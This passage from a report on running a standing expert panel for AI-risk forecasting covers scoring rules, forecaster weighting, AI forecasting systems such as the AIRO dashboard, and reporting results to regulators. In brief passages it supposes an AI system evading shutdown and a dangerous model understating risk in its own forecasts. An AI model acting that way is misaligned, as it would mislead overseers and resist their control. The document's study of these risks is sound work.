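This tests whether Farah's beliefs are consistent, but not whether 13% or 3% was right. An expert could forecast accidents over the next five years very well and still be wrong about catastrophe, because the ways AI could kill a tenth of humanity may have little in common with the ways it could kill 50 people. A good indicator would be a step toward the larger harm, such as an AI system that evades attempts to shut it down. A panel needs several indicators, because any one of them may turn out to be irrelevant.

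For slower changes, the organizers can ask about the same quantity at several dates. LEAP's median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, compared with about 1% when the question was written. If the share has already reached 14% by 2030, readers should discount the 2040 forecasts without waiting for 2040. A correct 2030 forecast would be weaker evidence about the 2040 forecasts, because growth could later stop if power companies can't build fast enough, or speed up if AI starts to run most factories.

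#### Reciprocal scoring

In *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and others described in 2021, people try to predict what another group of capable forecasters will say. The organizers divide the panel at random into two halves, and each member predicts the other half's median answer. If the other half's median for a catastrophe by 2100 is 5%, someone who predicted 6% scores better than someone who predicted 20%. The organizers can award prizes within a week. If panelists expect the other half to weigh the evidence well, their best prediction should be close to what they think the evidence supports. Murphy and colleagues list it among the methods LEAP may use.

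The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement even when the group is wrong. Suppose an engineer knows of a flaw in many power grids and believes the risk is 30%. If she expects the others to say 5%, the method rewards her for answering 5%, and the panel loses the information it most needed from her. All the panelists could even privately believe 20% and still report 5%, because each expects the others to.

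Reciprocal scoring has an additional problem in a standing panel, because the panel publishes its results. Once panelists have seen a median of 5%, the safest prediction for the next wave is 5% again. The series would look stable because panelists were copying earlier results. The organizers could reduce this by scoring predictions against new recruits who haven't yet seen the panel's results, or by keeping the medians for scored questions secret for a year. Both make the panel less useful or more expensive, so reciprocal scoring suits an occasional module better than the core questions.

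In either case, panelists should first state their own belief, unscored, and that answer should be the headline figure. Their predictions of each other's answers are still useful. If most experts give 10% and expect their colleagues to give 3%, for example, they are underestimating how worried their colleagues are.

### Who settles, who may appeal and what to archive

Before a question goes to the panel, its writers should be able to answer each item on this checklist:

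- Which source settles the question, and which version of its data counts?
- Must the event happen by the date, or must the source also report it by then?
- Which source comes next if the main one closes, changes its method or stays silent?
- If experts have to judge, how many are there, who appoints them and what exact statement do they vote on?
- Does silence mean No, or does it mean that the question has no answer?
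- What happens if the source is later found to be wrong?
- Do two people who read the criteria separately give the same answers for five invented borderline cases?
- If nothing outside the panel can settle the question, does the form tell panelists so?

The borderline cases are the most useful item. One for the Millennium Prize question could have been "A company publishes a computer-checked proof in September 2026, and the Clay Institute congratulates it but awards no prize." Two readers would probably have disagreed about how to settle that case, and the writers could then have fixed the criteria before 277 experts answered.

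Two staff members who didn't write the question should settle it independently, without seeing any individual forecasts. If they agree, they publish the result with a short explanation. If they disagree, three outside experts decide by majority. LEAP already keeps panelists out of the expert groups that settle several of its questions, and a long-running panel should extend this rule to anyone else who has forecast the question, including its own staff. A university or central bank that holds the archive could appoint the experts, so that the people running the panel don't choose them.

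Anyone who answered the question should have 60 days to appeal the decision. An appeal must identify a factual error or a conflict with the written criteria, so that a bad score alone is not grounds for one. Three reviewers who took no part in the original decision would hear the appeal and publish their reasons. After that, the result would stand for scores and prizes, even if the source later revised its data. The organizers should record major revisions beside the original result so that researchers can recalculate accuracy.

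If a problem appears while a question is still open, the organizers should immediately publish a dated clarification and invite panelists to update their forecasts. They should keep the earlier forecasts separate, because the panelists who made them may have been answering a different question.

The archive should hold the screen that panelists saw, every clarification, a saved copy of the source and its data, the experts' votes and the reasons for each decision. A web address isn't enough, because many of the pages that LEAP's questions link to will probably have disappeared by 2040. When the panel settles a question, it should publish all of this except the names of experts who need anonymity.

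## Scoring panelists, combining their answers and using AI forecasters

After settling a question, the organizers can score everyone's forecasts. Scores give panelists a reason to answer carefully and might also show whose forecasts deserve more weight. A good scoring formula solves most of the incentive problem, but identifying the best forecasters is much harder, even in surveys with decades of results.

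### Two scores that reward honesty

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Gita sees a 20% chance that an AI error will black out a large city next year. She scores (0.2 − 0)², or 0.04, if it doesn't happen and (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if it does. Someone who answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

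The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that panelists expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. Suppose Gita believes the probability is q but reports p. Her expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If a panelist believes an event has probability q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Her report affects only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q. If she believes 20% and says so, her expected score is 0.16. If she says 5% to sound less alarmist, it rises to 0.1825.

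For quantile forecasts, the equivalent is the *pinball loss*. If x is the forecast for the quantile at level τ (0.75 for the 75th percentile) and y is the outcome, then:

loss = τ(y − x) if the outcome is at or above the forecast

loss = (1 − τ)(x − y) if the outcome is below it

Suppose Hugo forecasts cybercrime losses, and the result is $50 billion.

| Quantile | Hugo's forecast | Calculation | Loss |
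|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25th percentile | $20 billion | 0.25 × 30 | 7.50 |
| 50th percentile | $30 billion | 0.50 × 20 | 10.00 |
| 75th percentile | $45 billion | 0.75 × 5 | 3.75 |
| Average | | | 7.08 |

This score is also proper. If Hugo raises his 75th percentile by $1 billion, his loss falls by 0.75 when the outcome is higher and rises by 0.25 when it is lower. The two effects balance when the outcome is three times as likely to be below his figure as above it, which is what a 75th percentile means. The loss is in billions of dollars here and in percentage points elsewhere, so the organizers should divide it by a scale fixed in advance, such as the quantity's typical yearly change, before averaging across questions.

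Some scores look reasonable but are not proper. If Gita's penalty were the plain distance between p and o, her expected penalty would be 0.2(1 − p) + 0.8p, or 0.2 + 0.6p, so she should report 0% even though she believes 20%. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (Rich and Tracy, 2021) used a score based on plain distances for the ECB panel's density forecasts because outliers affect it less. That is harmless in research on old forecasts (squared distances gave similar results), but panelists paid by such a score would learn to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

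The outcome of one rare event provides little evidence about whether 0.3% or 3% was the better forecast, so the organizers should ask about many such events. If 100 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening, there is only a 5% chance that none happens, compared with 74% if each has a 0.3% chance. Asking about 100 small AI-related accidents could therefore help tell apart forecasts that differ tenfold, which one question about catastrophe can't do, but only for that kind of accident.

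### Paying for accuracy without encouraging gambles

A prize for the best score removes the incentive to report honestly that a proper scoring rule creates. Suppose ten panelists all believe that an event has a 20% chance, and the organizers offer $1,000 for the lowest Brier score, split equally if there is a tie. If everyone reports 20%, each expects $100. A panelist who instead reports 19%, or even 0%, wins the whole prize whenever the event doesn't happen, and so expects $800.

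Asking many questions has limited benefit, because a single strong model can raise the results on a dozen AI questions at once. A panelist who exaggerates the pace of progress on all of them will usually score badly but has a better chance of coming first than an honest colleague. In a 300-person panel, different people with extreme forecasts would then top the ranking each year.

The organizers can fix this by making each person's reward depend only on their own score. They could give each panelist a separate lottery for $200, with a chance of winning equal to one-tenth of (1 − Brier score). A lottery works better than a direct payment because cautious people may move a paid forecast toward 50% to avoid a very bad score. With a single prize they can only win or lose, so even a cautious person should maximize the chance of winning.

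With 339 experts, as in LEAP, and a typical score of 0.16, about 28 people would win and the lottery would cost roughly $5,700. Holding it once a quarter, for one settled question chosen at random, would cost about $23,000 a year. The incentive is weak, because Gita would lose only 45 cents in expected winnings by saying 5% instead of 20%. Prompt feedback probably improves accuracy more, and it costs almost nothing.

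Panelists also answer different questions, so the organizers need a fair way to compare them. The easiest is to subtract from each panelist's score the average score of everyone else who answered the same question. Panelists can't influence the others' average, so they still do best by reporting what they believe. Total scores are misleading when participation varies. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one AI system placed 33rd among 1,130 people in a seasonal tournament on Metaculus, the public forecasting platform. It also placed 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

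### Whether better forecasters can be found and weighted

If some panelists are reliably more accurate, giving them more weight should improve the combined forecast. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) tested this on the ECB's survey by dropping extreme forecasts, weighting people by past performance and estimating the best weights statistically. Few methods beat the simple average for growth or unemployment. More did for inflation, but after allowing for the number of methods tried, the paper cautioned against assuming that the gains would last. The allowance matters because 20 independent, useless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, have a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent success.

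A small example shows why equal weights are hard to beat. Suppose Ines and Jonas make independent, unbiased errors, typically of 1.0 points for Ines and 1.2 for Jonas. The best weights are 59% for Ines and 41% for Jonas, which make the combined forecast's typical error 1.6% smaller than equal weights do. If the organizers swap these weights by mistake, the error is 4.8% larger than with equal weights. After ten outcomes, Jonas will have the better record 29% of the time by luck. Giving the larger weight to whoever has the better record would therefore do slightly worse on average than equal weights.

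Studies disagree about whether some forecasters are consistently more accurate than others. Rich and Tracy summarize two studies that compared each forecaster's squared errors with the average for the same round. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2012) found that most of the 309 US forecasters they studied were about equally good, apart from a small group who did very badly. Meyler (2020) found little evidence that some forecasters in the ECB's panel were better than others.

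Rich and Tracy used a more flexible method on ECB surveys from 1999 to 2018. For each forecaster, they fitted a line:

forecaster's error = α + λ × average error of the panel

If all forecasters were equally good, everyone would have α = 0 and λ = 1. This hypothesis was rejected in 11 of 12 tests, which covered point and density forecasts of three variables at two horizons. Most forecasters were good in some periods and bad in others. Those with a negative α usually had a λ above 1, so they did well in calm periods and badly in turbulent ones. Others had the opposite pattern. The table gives the estimated ranks of four of the 28 forecasters who predicted unemployment one year ahead.

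| Forecaster | Average error 0.25 points | 0.5 points | 0.75 points | 1.25 points | 2 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No. 1 | 1st | 5th | 15th | 20th | 23rd |
| No. 96 | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 6th | 7th |
| No. 91 | 25th | 9th | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| No. 36 | 27th | 28th | 28th | 28th | 28th |

An organizer who set the weights in a calm year would have given No. 1 the most weight and No. 91 very little, just before a crisis in which No. 91 performed best on the panel. The organizer of an AI panel could make the same mistake by setting weights after a year of steady benchmark gains, and then rely most on the people least able to anticipate a breakthrough.

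Density forecasts are more promising than point forecasts for identifying skilled forecasters. For density forecasts, a person's relative accuracy on one variable or horizon typically had a correlation of 0.7–0.8 with their relative accuracy on another, compared with 0.2–0.4 for point forecasts. But Rich and Tracy included only people with at least 50 forecasts of the same variable, which would take twelve and a half years to collect in a quarterly AI panel.

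The headline figure should therefore weight all panelists equally. Once enough questions have resolved, the organizers can publish an accuracy-weighted version beside it, using a formula fixed in advance. When a panelist's scores are persistently very poor, like No. 36's, the organizers should first check whether that person misunderstood the form.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

For AI risk, a bigger problem with weighting panelists by accuracy is that their accuracy on questions that resolve soon may be unrelated to their accuracy on the questions that matter most. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. Thirty-eight of these have since resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on them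 with their long-run views. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Short-run skill may still matter. With 169 people, a correlation would have a margin of error of about 0.15, and luck on only 38 questions would make any real relationship look weaker. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16. But given this result, nobody can currently use short-run scores to decide between an expert who puts the risk at 20% and a superforecaster who puts it at 0.1%.

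Experts and superforecasters were also nearly equally accurate overall, although both underestimated AI progress. Participants gave the following probabilities to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
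| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and one of 2.3% gets 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The superforecasters made up the difference on other questions, such as those about climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So the participants weren't biased against technology in general, and a panel that corrected all its forecasts for excessive caution would have made the climate forecasts worse.

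Two crude methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, beat the typical participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a much larger gain than economists have found from sophisticated weighting of forecasts. The median may have beaten the no-change forecast, but there was no sign that it beat the trend forecast. A standing panel should always score both methods alongside its members, so that readers can see what the experts add.

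### What whole panels miss

Averaging panelists' answers removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. In the ECB's survey, forecasts of inflation two years ahead were too low by an average of 5.19 percentage points from 2020 to 2023, when a pandemic and a war surprised nearly everyone. Over the whole period from 1999 to 2023, the panel's errors were comparable to those of the ECB's own projections, so the forecasters weren't unusually bad.

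If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, and everyone's errors are typically the same size, then the average of n forecasters is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average forecast of the 58 people who answer a typical ECB round is about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters, and the average of 1,000 people would be barely more accurate. Recruiting more people still helps show what different experts think, but it does little to reduce the error when an event surprises them all.

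LEAP is too young to have a track record, and its organizers don't appear to have published accuracy scores for the first questions to resolve. Early results on LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium Prize Problems suggest that panelists expected too little progress. But early results are a biased sample, because underestimates of progress can be proved wrong within months, and overestimates only at their deadlines.

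A survey whose questions all had the same short deadline gives a fairer picture. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025.

| Question | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath score | 2% (24% after a new model) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on OSWorld, a test of computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 35% | 62% | 82% |
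| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well but were much less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. An outdated revenue baseline explains only part of that error. The correct baseline was about $6.4 billion. Tripling it would have given $19.2 billion, and that was at the upper end of the growth many respondents expected.

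They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about what they would have scored by answering 50% each time. The worst forecast was the 30%, which was for the risk that could kill the most people, though three questions are a very small sample.

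These respondents aren't representative of experts generally, because they came mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-run forecasts as those who expected it later, so here too short-run results did little to settle a long-run disagreement.

Results on *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, are more encouraging in much larger samples. *The knowability of the future* covers about one million settled prediction-market contracts from four platforms. For example, events that the markets priced at 30% happened about 30% of the time, even when forecasts were early and information scarce. In October 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published what appears to be the final version.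 However, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that more detailed analyses found consistent over- or underestimation in some highly consequential areas.

That exception is important for AI risk. If a few hundred disasters given a 1% chance really happened 3% of the time, the error would be too small to notice in a sample of a million. The forecasts also looked hours to years ahead, not decades. An AI panel should therefore report calibration separately for harms and for benchmarks, and never treat a good record on one as evidence of good calibration on the other.

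### How good AI forecasters have become

By mid-2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some questions from prediction platforms and uses software to generate others from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

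The comparison becomes less reliable over time because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated their performance since then, though it planned a new round for late 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the platform questions are easy to answer from sports or climate records. It also complains that nobody has explored whether the top systems are forecasting independently or repackaging market prices. That complaint is reasonable, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

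Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, with a negative number meaning the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' relative score |
|---|---:|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
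| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove the two sides were equal, and the four highest-ranked individuals were still human. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a range of plausible values for the spring result of −4.87 to 2.37, which allows for a modest lead on either side.

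Selection matters much more for bots than for economists. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, nearly 12 points worse than the best ten. Bots can differ greatly in quality, from careful research systems to hobby projects, so an organizer gains a lot by leaving out the weak ones.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks. It uses the four models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The headline figure is the unweighted median.

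The dashboard covers the death of at least 10% of humanity, from AI or from any cause, as well as smaller harms and AI-enabled loss of human control. Its severity levels for the smaller harms combine deaths, illness and economic damage, so $220 billion in damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the first results with the answers LEAP's experts gave to similar questions in May and June.

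| Deadline | AI catastrophe: models | AI catastrophe: experts | Any catastrophe: models | Any catastrophe: experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' median estimates for an AI catastrophe imply a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 at first, about 1 in 700 for the rest of the period to 2030, and about 1 in 350 from then until 2050. The experts' medians imply a nearly constant yearly risk. The models' estimates may reflect a steep rise in danger as AI improves, but the median can also come from different models at different dates, so the organizers should check whether each model's own estimates show the same rise.

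AIRO also asks how the risk depends on AI progress. The models forecast the top score on the capability index six months ahead, then estimate the risks if progress is faster or slower than they expect. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise a 0.47% risk to about 0.67%. Answering hundreds of such questions would exhaust a human panelist.

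The ensemble is narrow because OpenAI and Anthropic made all four of its first models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5). Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and with only four members, one replacement can move the median a long way. If the two middle forecasts were 5.5% and 6.5%, replacing GPT-6 Astra with a new model that answered 1% would lower the median from 6% to 3.5%, although no model had changed its forecast. This is the composition effect again, and it could happen several times a year.

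### Parallel series, check on drift or replacement

AI forecasts are most useful to a standing panel as a separate series beside the human one. They can fill the weeks between waves, and a wide gap between models and experts gives the organizers something specific to investigate. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who regularly survey experts about American democracy, already does this. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts from three AI companies beside the experts' answers on six events, and keeps resolved and canceled questions visible. But one company's forecasts date from June 16, while experts could answer until July 27. A panel on AI risk should run the models on the day each wave opens and again on the day it closes, which would also show how much the news changed in between.

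When a new model enters the series, the organizers should run it beside the old one for at least two months and publish the difference, just as they would run an overlap wave for a reworded question. They should also keep one open-weight model in the series permanently. Companies withdraw commercial models, but an organizer with a copy of the weights can still run the same model in 2046.

Such a frozen model could help detect question drift. The organizers would give it the old and new wording of a question several hundred times each, with the same background documents, and compare the answers. This costs very little, so they could test ten drafts before choosing one for the panel. The method works only if wording affects the model's answers and the panelists' answers in similar ways, which the organizers can check whenever people answer both versions in an overlap wave. Until the effects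 have matched on a dozen or so questions, the organizers should use the model only to flag possible drift, not to adjust the human series.

Replacing the panel with models would be a mistake, even if the models became clearly more accurate. The panel exists to record what experts expect, and a model's forecast can't show that economists and computer scientists have started to disagree. Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't validate estimates for 2050, whether the forecaster is an AI or a superforecaster. And the models search the web, where they can find LEAP's published medians, so closing the panel would remove one of their few independent sources.

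Using AI models to forecast the risks from AI also creates a conflict of interest. AI companies decide how their models discuss danger, so a change in training could move the forecast while the real risk stayed the same. A dangerous model might also understate the risk, making the forecast least reliable when it mattered most. The models' estimates are currently higher than the experts', so they show no obvious sign of understatement. Still, the organizers should include models from more companies and at least one old model with limited abilities. If only the newest models' risk estimates fall, outside researchers should find out why before anyone treats the drop as reassuring.

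### When panelists consult AI

Many panelists will ask an AI system for help whatever the rules are. If they all ask similar systems, their errors could become more correlated. For example, if the errors of 300 experts have a correlation of 0.05, the panel is equivalent to about 19 independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.10, it is equivalent to fewer than ten.

AI help can also create a false trend. If experts put a risk at 3% on average, but 40% of them copy a model's estimate of 6%, the panel's average is 4.2%. If next year's model gives an estimate of 9%, the average rises to 5.4%, and readers will think that experts have become more worried.

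Banning panelists from using AI wouldn't work, because the organizers can't see what a panelist does in another window, and the ban would put those who obeyed it at a disadvantage. It could also make the forecasts worse. In an experiment with two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* found that showing the models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17–28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate. People may also benefit from seeing a model's forecast, but the organizers will usually get more from two separate forecasts than from one that already takes the other into account.

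A two-step form would preserve most of this separation. On core questions, panelists would first answer without AI. They could then consult any AI system they liked and give a second answer, naming the system and saying whether they had recently seen a published AI forecast of the same risk. The headline series would use the first answers. The panel should pay members the same amount whatever they disclose, so that nobody has a reason to hide their use of AI.

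The first answer won't be completely independent of AI, because an expert who has discussed AI risk with a chatbot all year can't forget those conversations. By the 2030s, forecasting without AI may seem as artificial as forecasting without a spreadsheet. If the organizers then want to make the second answer the headline figure, they can use years of paired answers from the same people to link the two series.

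## Reporting results so that governments and companies can use them

A panel can produce careful forecasts and still have no influence if the results arrive after a decision has been made or aren't relevant to any decision. The ECB's survey has largely avoided both problems, mainly because the ECB both runs the survey and makes the decisions it informs.

### How the ECB uses its survey

The euro-area central banks publish their own projections in early March, June, September and December. The survey takes place in the months between. According to Allayioti and colleagues, this timing lets staff check their latest projections against the survey and use it as a starting point for the next ones. If outside forecasters surveyed in April expect much higher inflation than staff projected in March, staff have several weeks to find out why before they finish the June projections.

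The results go to the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, for its monetary policy meetings. The public gets them on the working day after each meeting. In the ECB (2024) summary of an event for the survey's 25th anniversary, the bank's president, Christine Lagarde, called the survey a valuable input to the Council for more than 100 rounds. That is the bank's opinion of its own survey, and it would be hard to prove that any particular interest-rate decision depended on it.

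The ECB also adds topical questions, and had asked 68 by early 2024. In early April 2020, before official data could show the pandemic's economic damage, it asked forecasters what they expected. Most thought severe restrictions would last until the end of April and economic activity wouldn't return to its earlier level before 2022. They also expected weak demand to lower inflation more than supply problems raised it. Although these answers were uncertain, policymakers could use them to prepare for several possible outcomes.

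The ECB used the survey more directly in its strategy review, which ended in July 2021. The bank had aimed to keep inflation "below, but close to, 2%", and in 2019 and 2020 it asked forecasters which rates they thought fitted that description. Nearly all gave a range. Every forecaster accepted 1.8% and 1.9%, and more than three-quarters also accepted 1.7% and 2.0%. The Council could see that the phrase left room for interpretation, and it replaced it with a symmetric target of 2%, which treats inflation above and below the target as equally undesirable.

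The spread of individual long-run forecasts was more informative than their average. Before an earlier review in 2003, the forecasts clustered around 1.5%, 1.8% and 2.0%. After the bank clarified its aim that year, they formed a single peak at 2.0%. The average gave little sign of this change, staying between 1.8% and 2.0% from 1999 to 2019. In 2022 and 2023 it rose to 2.1%. The most common forecast was still 2.0%, but a minority expected 2.5% or more. Readers could not have told from the average alone whether this was the reason for the rise or whether most forecasters had become slightly doubtful about the target. That minority had largely disappeared by early 2024, when 55% of forecasters answered exactly 2.0%.

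### What an AI panel can copy

Companies decide what AI to train and release, while several governments and the European Union decide what to allow. Because no single body makes the main decisions, an AI panel can't plan its year around one committee, but it can publish its reporting dates a year ahead so that ministries and companies know when to expect the next results.

The panel also has to report quickly. LEAP's second wave closed on September 15, 2025, and the results appeared eight weeks later (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The institute cut the delay to about three weeks for the eighth wave, which is a reasonable limit for a panel that also has to check its data. If a report takes longer, panelists might already have changed their forecasts by the time readers use them.

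Showing the results to decision-makers first is harder to justify for AI than for interest rates. The ECB has one Council to inform for one meeting, whereas an AI panel would have to choose which governments and companies get a preview. A company could also profit from seeing forecasts about regulation or its competitors' revenue before investors do. The safest rule is to send everyone the full report at the same time and offer briefings afterward.

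On June 12, 2026, two days after LEAP's ninth wave closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The panel had just forecast when the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute explained that the order didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already out. A short extra survey could have asked how long the suspension would last and whether other models would face one. The report should also mention such near misses, because an official who reads only that the question is still open may conclude that no government has restricted a model.

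An AI panel can also test how people understand a rule, as the ECB did with its inflation aim. Many company safety policies contain thresholds at which stricter precautions apply. The organizers could describe five levels of AI capability and ask panelists for the lowest level that meets a particular company's threshold. If half choose the second level and half choose the fourth, the company should clarify its policy before anyone argues about whether its AI has reached the threshold.

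### AI decisions that depend on expectations

Some of these thresholds depend on forecasts. Anthropic's safety policy includes one for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" rather than what it had observed from current ones. Outsiders can't check an expectation as they would a test score, but they can find out whether other informed people share it.

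LEAP's fourth wave was about AI's role in AI research, but the results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted concerned a programming test, hiring, company valuations and data centers. None of these directly measures how much faster AI research has become. It would be more useful to give the panelists Anthropic's definition and ask them for the probability that progress will meet it within two years. They would lack Anthropic's internal data, so their disagreement wouldn't prove the company wrong, but it would be a good reason to ask the company for its evidence.

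European regulators may soon need similar forecasts. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, according to the *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs* who led the drafting of that chapter, and signing it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal for companies to estimate when a future model may exceed the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that officials and companies have also discussed combining these estimates into an industry-wide view. Every estimate would come from a company with an interest in the answer. An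 independent panel could answer the same question in the same month, and regulators could look into any large gap between the panel's estimates and the companies'.

Budget offices also need expectations about growth, because tax revenue depends on it. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters. If that difference lasted ten years, the economy would be about 5% larger. Karger and colleagues thank attendees of a seminar at the Congressional Budget Office for their comments, so officials there have at least discussed the results.

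That seminar seems to be the closest thing to official use on public record. No law, regulation or government decision appears to have relied on LEAP or a similar survey of AI experts. Officials may read such surveys without citing them, and LEAP published its first results only in November 2025. But Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that politicians are hard to persuade with forecasts of any kind. A panel probably has a better chance with staff who already need a number for a budget projection or a risk report.

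### Checking a reported change

LEAP's first repeated question shows what such staff should check before using a result. In 2025 and in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040. On the scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, level 8 a technology of the century (such as electricity) and level 9 a technology of the millennium (such as the printing press). The table combines results from Murphy and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute.

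| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of level 8 or higher, average of all experts in the wave | 63% | 70% |
| Chance of level 9 or higher, average of all experts in the wave | 32% | 35% |
| Average level, experts who answered both times | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Average level, superforecasters who answered both times | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Average level, public | 7.18 | 7.25 |
| Experts who answered both times and thought level 8 most likely | 38% | 53% |

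The first two rows could partly reflect a change in who responded, but the rows for people who answered both times can't. Chance could still explain a small rise. The published summary gives no margin of error, but readers can estimate a rough one. At least 204 of the 264 people who answered both times must be experts, because the panel had only 60 superforecasters. About a quarter of participants moved by more than one point, which is consistent with a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points. The margin of error for the experts' average change is then about 0.12 points, so their rise of 0.20 is probably not due to chance.

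The institute describes the question as a repeat. To confirm that the wording didn't change, a researcher would have to compare the complete screens, including any values the form filled in by default, since LEAP has experimented with those. The surrounding questions did change. In 2026, panelists also answered questions about artificial general intelligence, and having just thought about machines that outperform professionals might have led them to rate AI's impact higher.

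*Did the horizon change?* The date stayed at 2040, but it was about nine months closer. This should make people slightly more certain without raising their average estimate. If uncertainty grows with the square root of time, cutting the horizon from 15.4 to 14.7 years reduces that uncertainty by about 2%, which is far too little to explain why so many more experts now consider level 8 the most likely.

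*Did beliefs change?* Members of the public also had a shorter horizon and nine more months of surveys, but their average rose by only 0.07. If the form or repeated practice had caused the experts' rise, the public's average should have risen by a similar amount, unless its members read the questions less closely. A change in beliefs is therefore the most likely explanation. The organizers can't tell from the numbers whether experts became more impressed by AI's abilities, expected faster adoption, or came to use "technology of the century" more loosely, but they could look for the answer in panelists' written explanations.

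A fair headline would be "The same experts now expect AI to have a slightly greater impact by 2040, and most changed their rating by no more than one point." The institute's title, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, is misleading because the repeated question was about the size of AI's impact. There were no earlier answers to the wave's question about when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

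The report should also show the distribution of answers beside the average, because a shift can be clearer in the most common answer than in the average, as it was in the ECB's long-run inflation forecasts.

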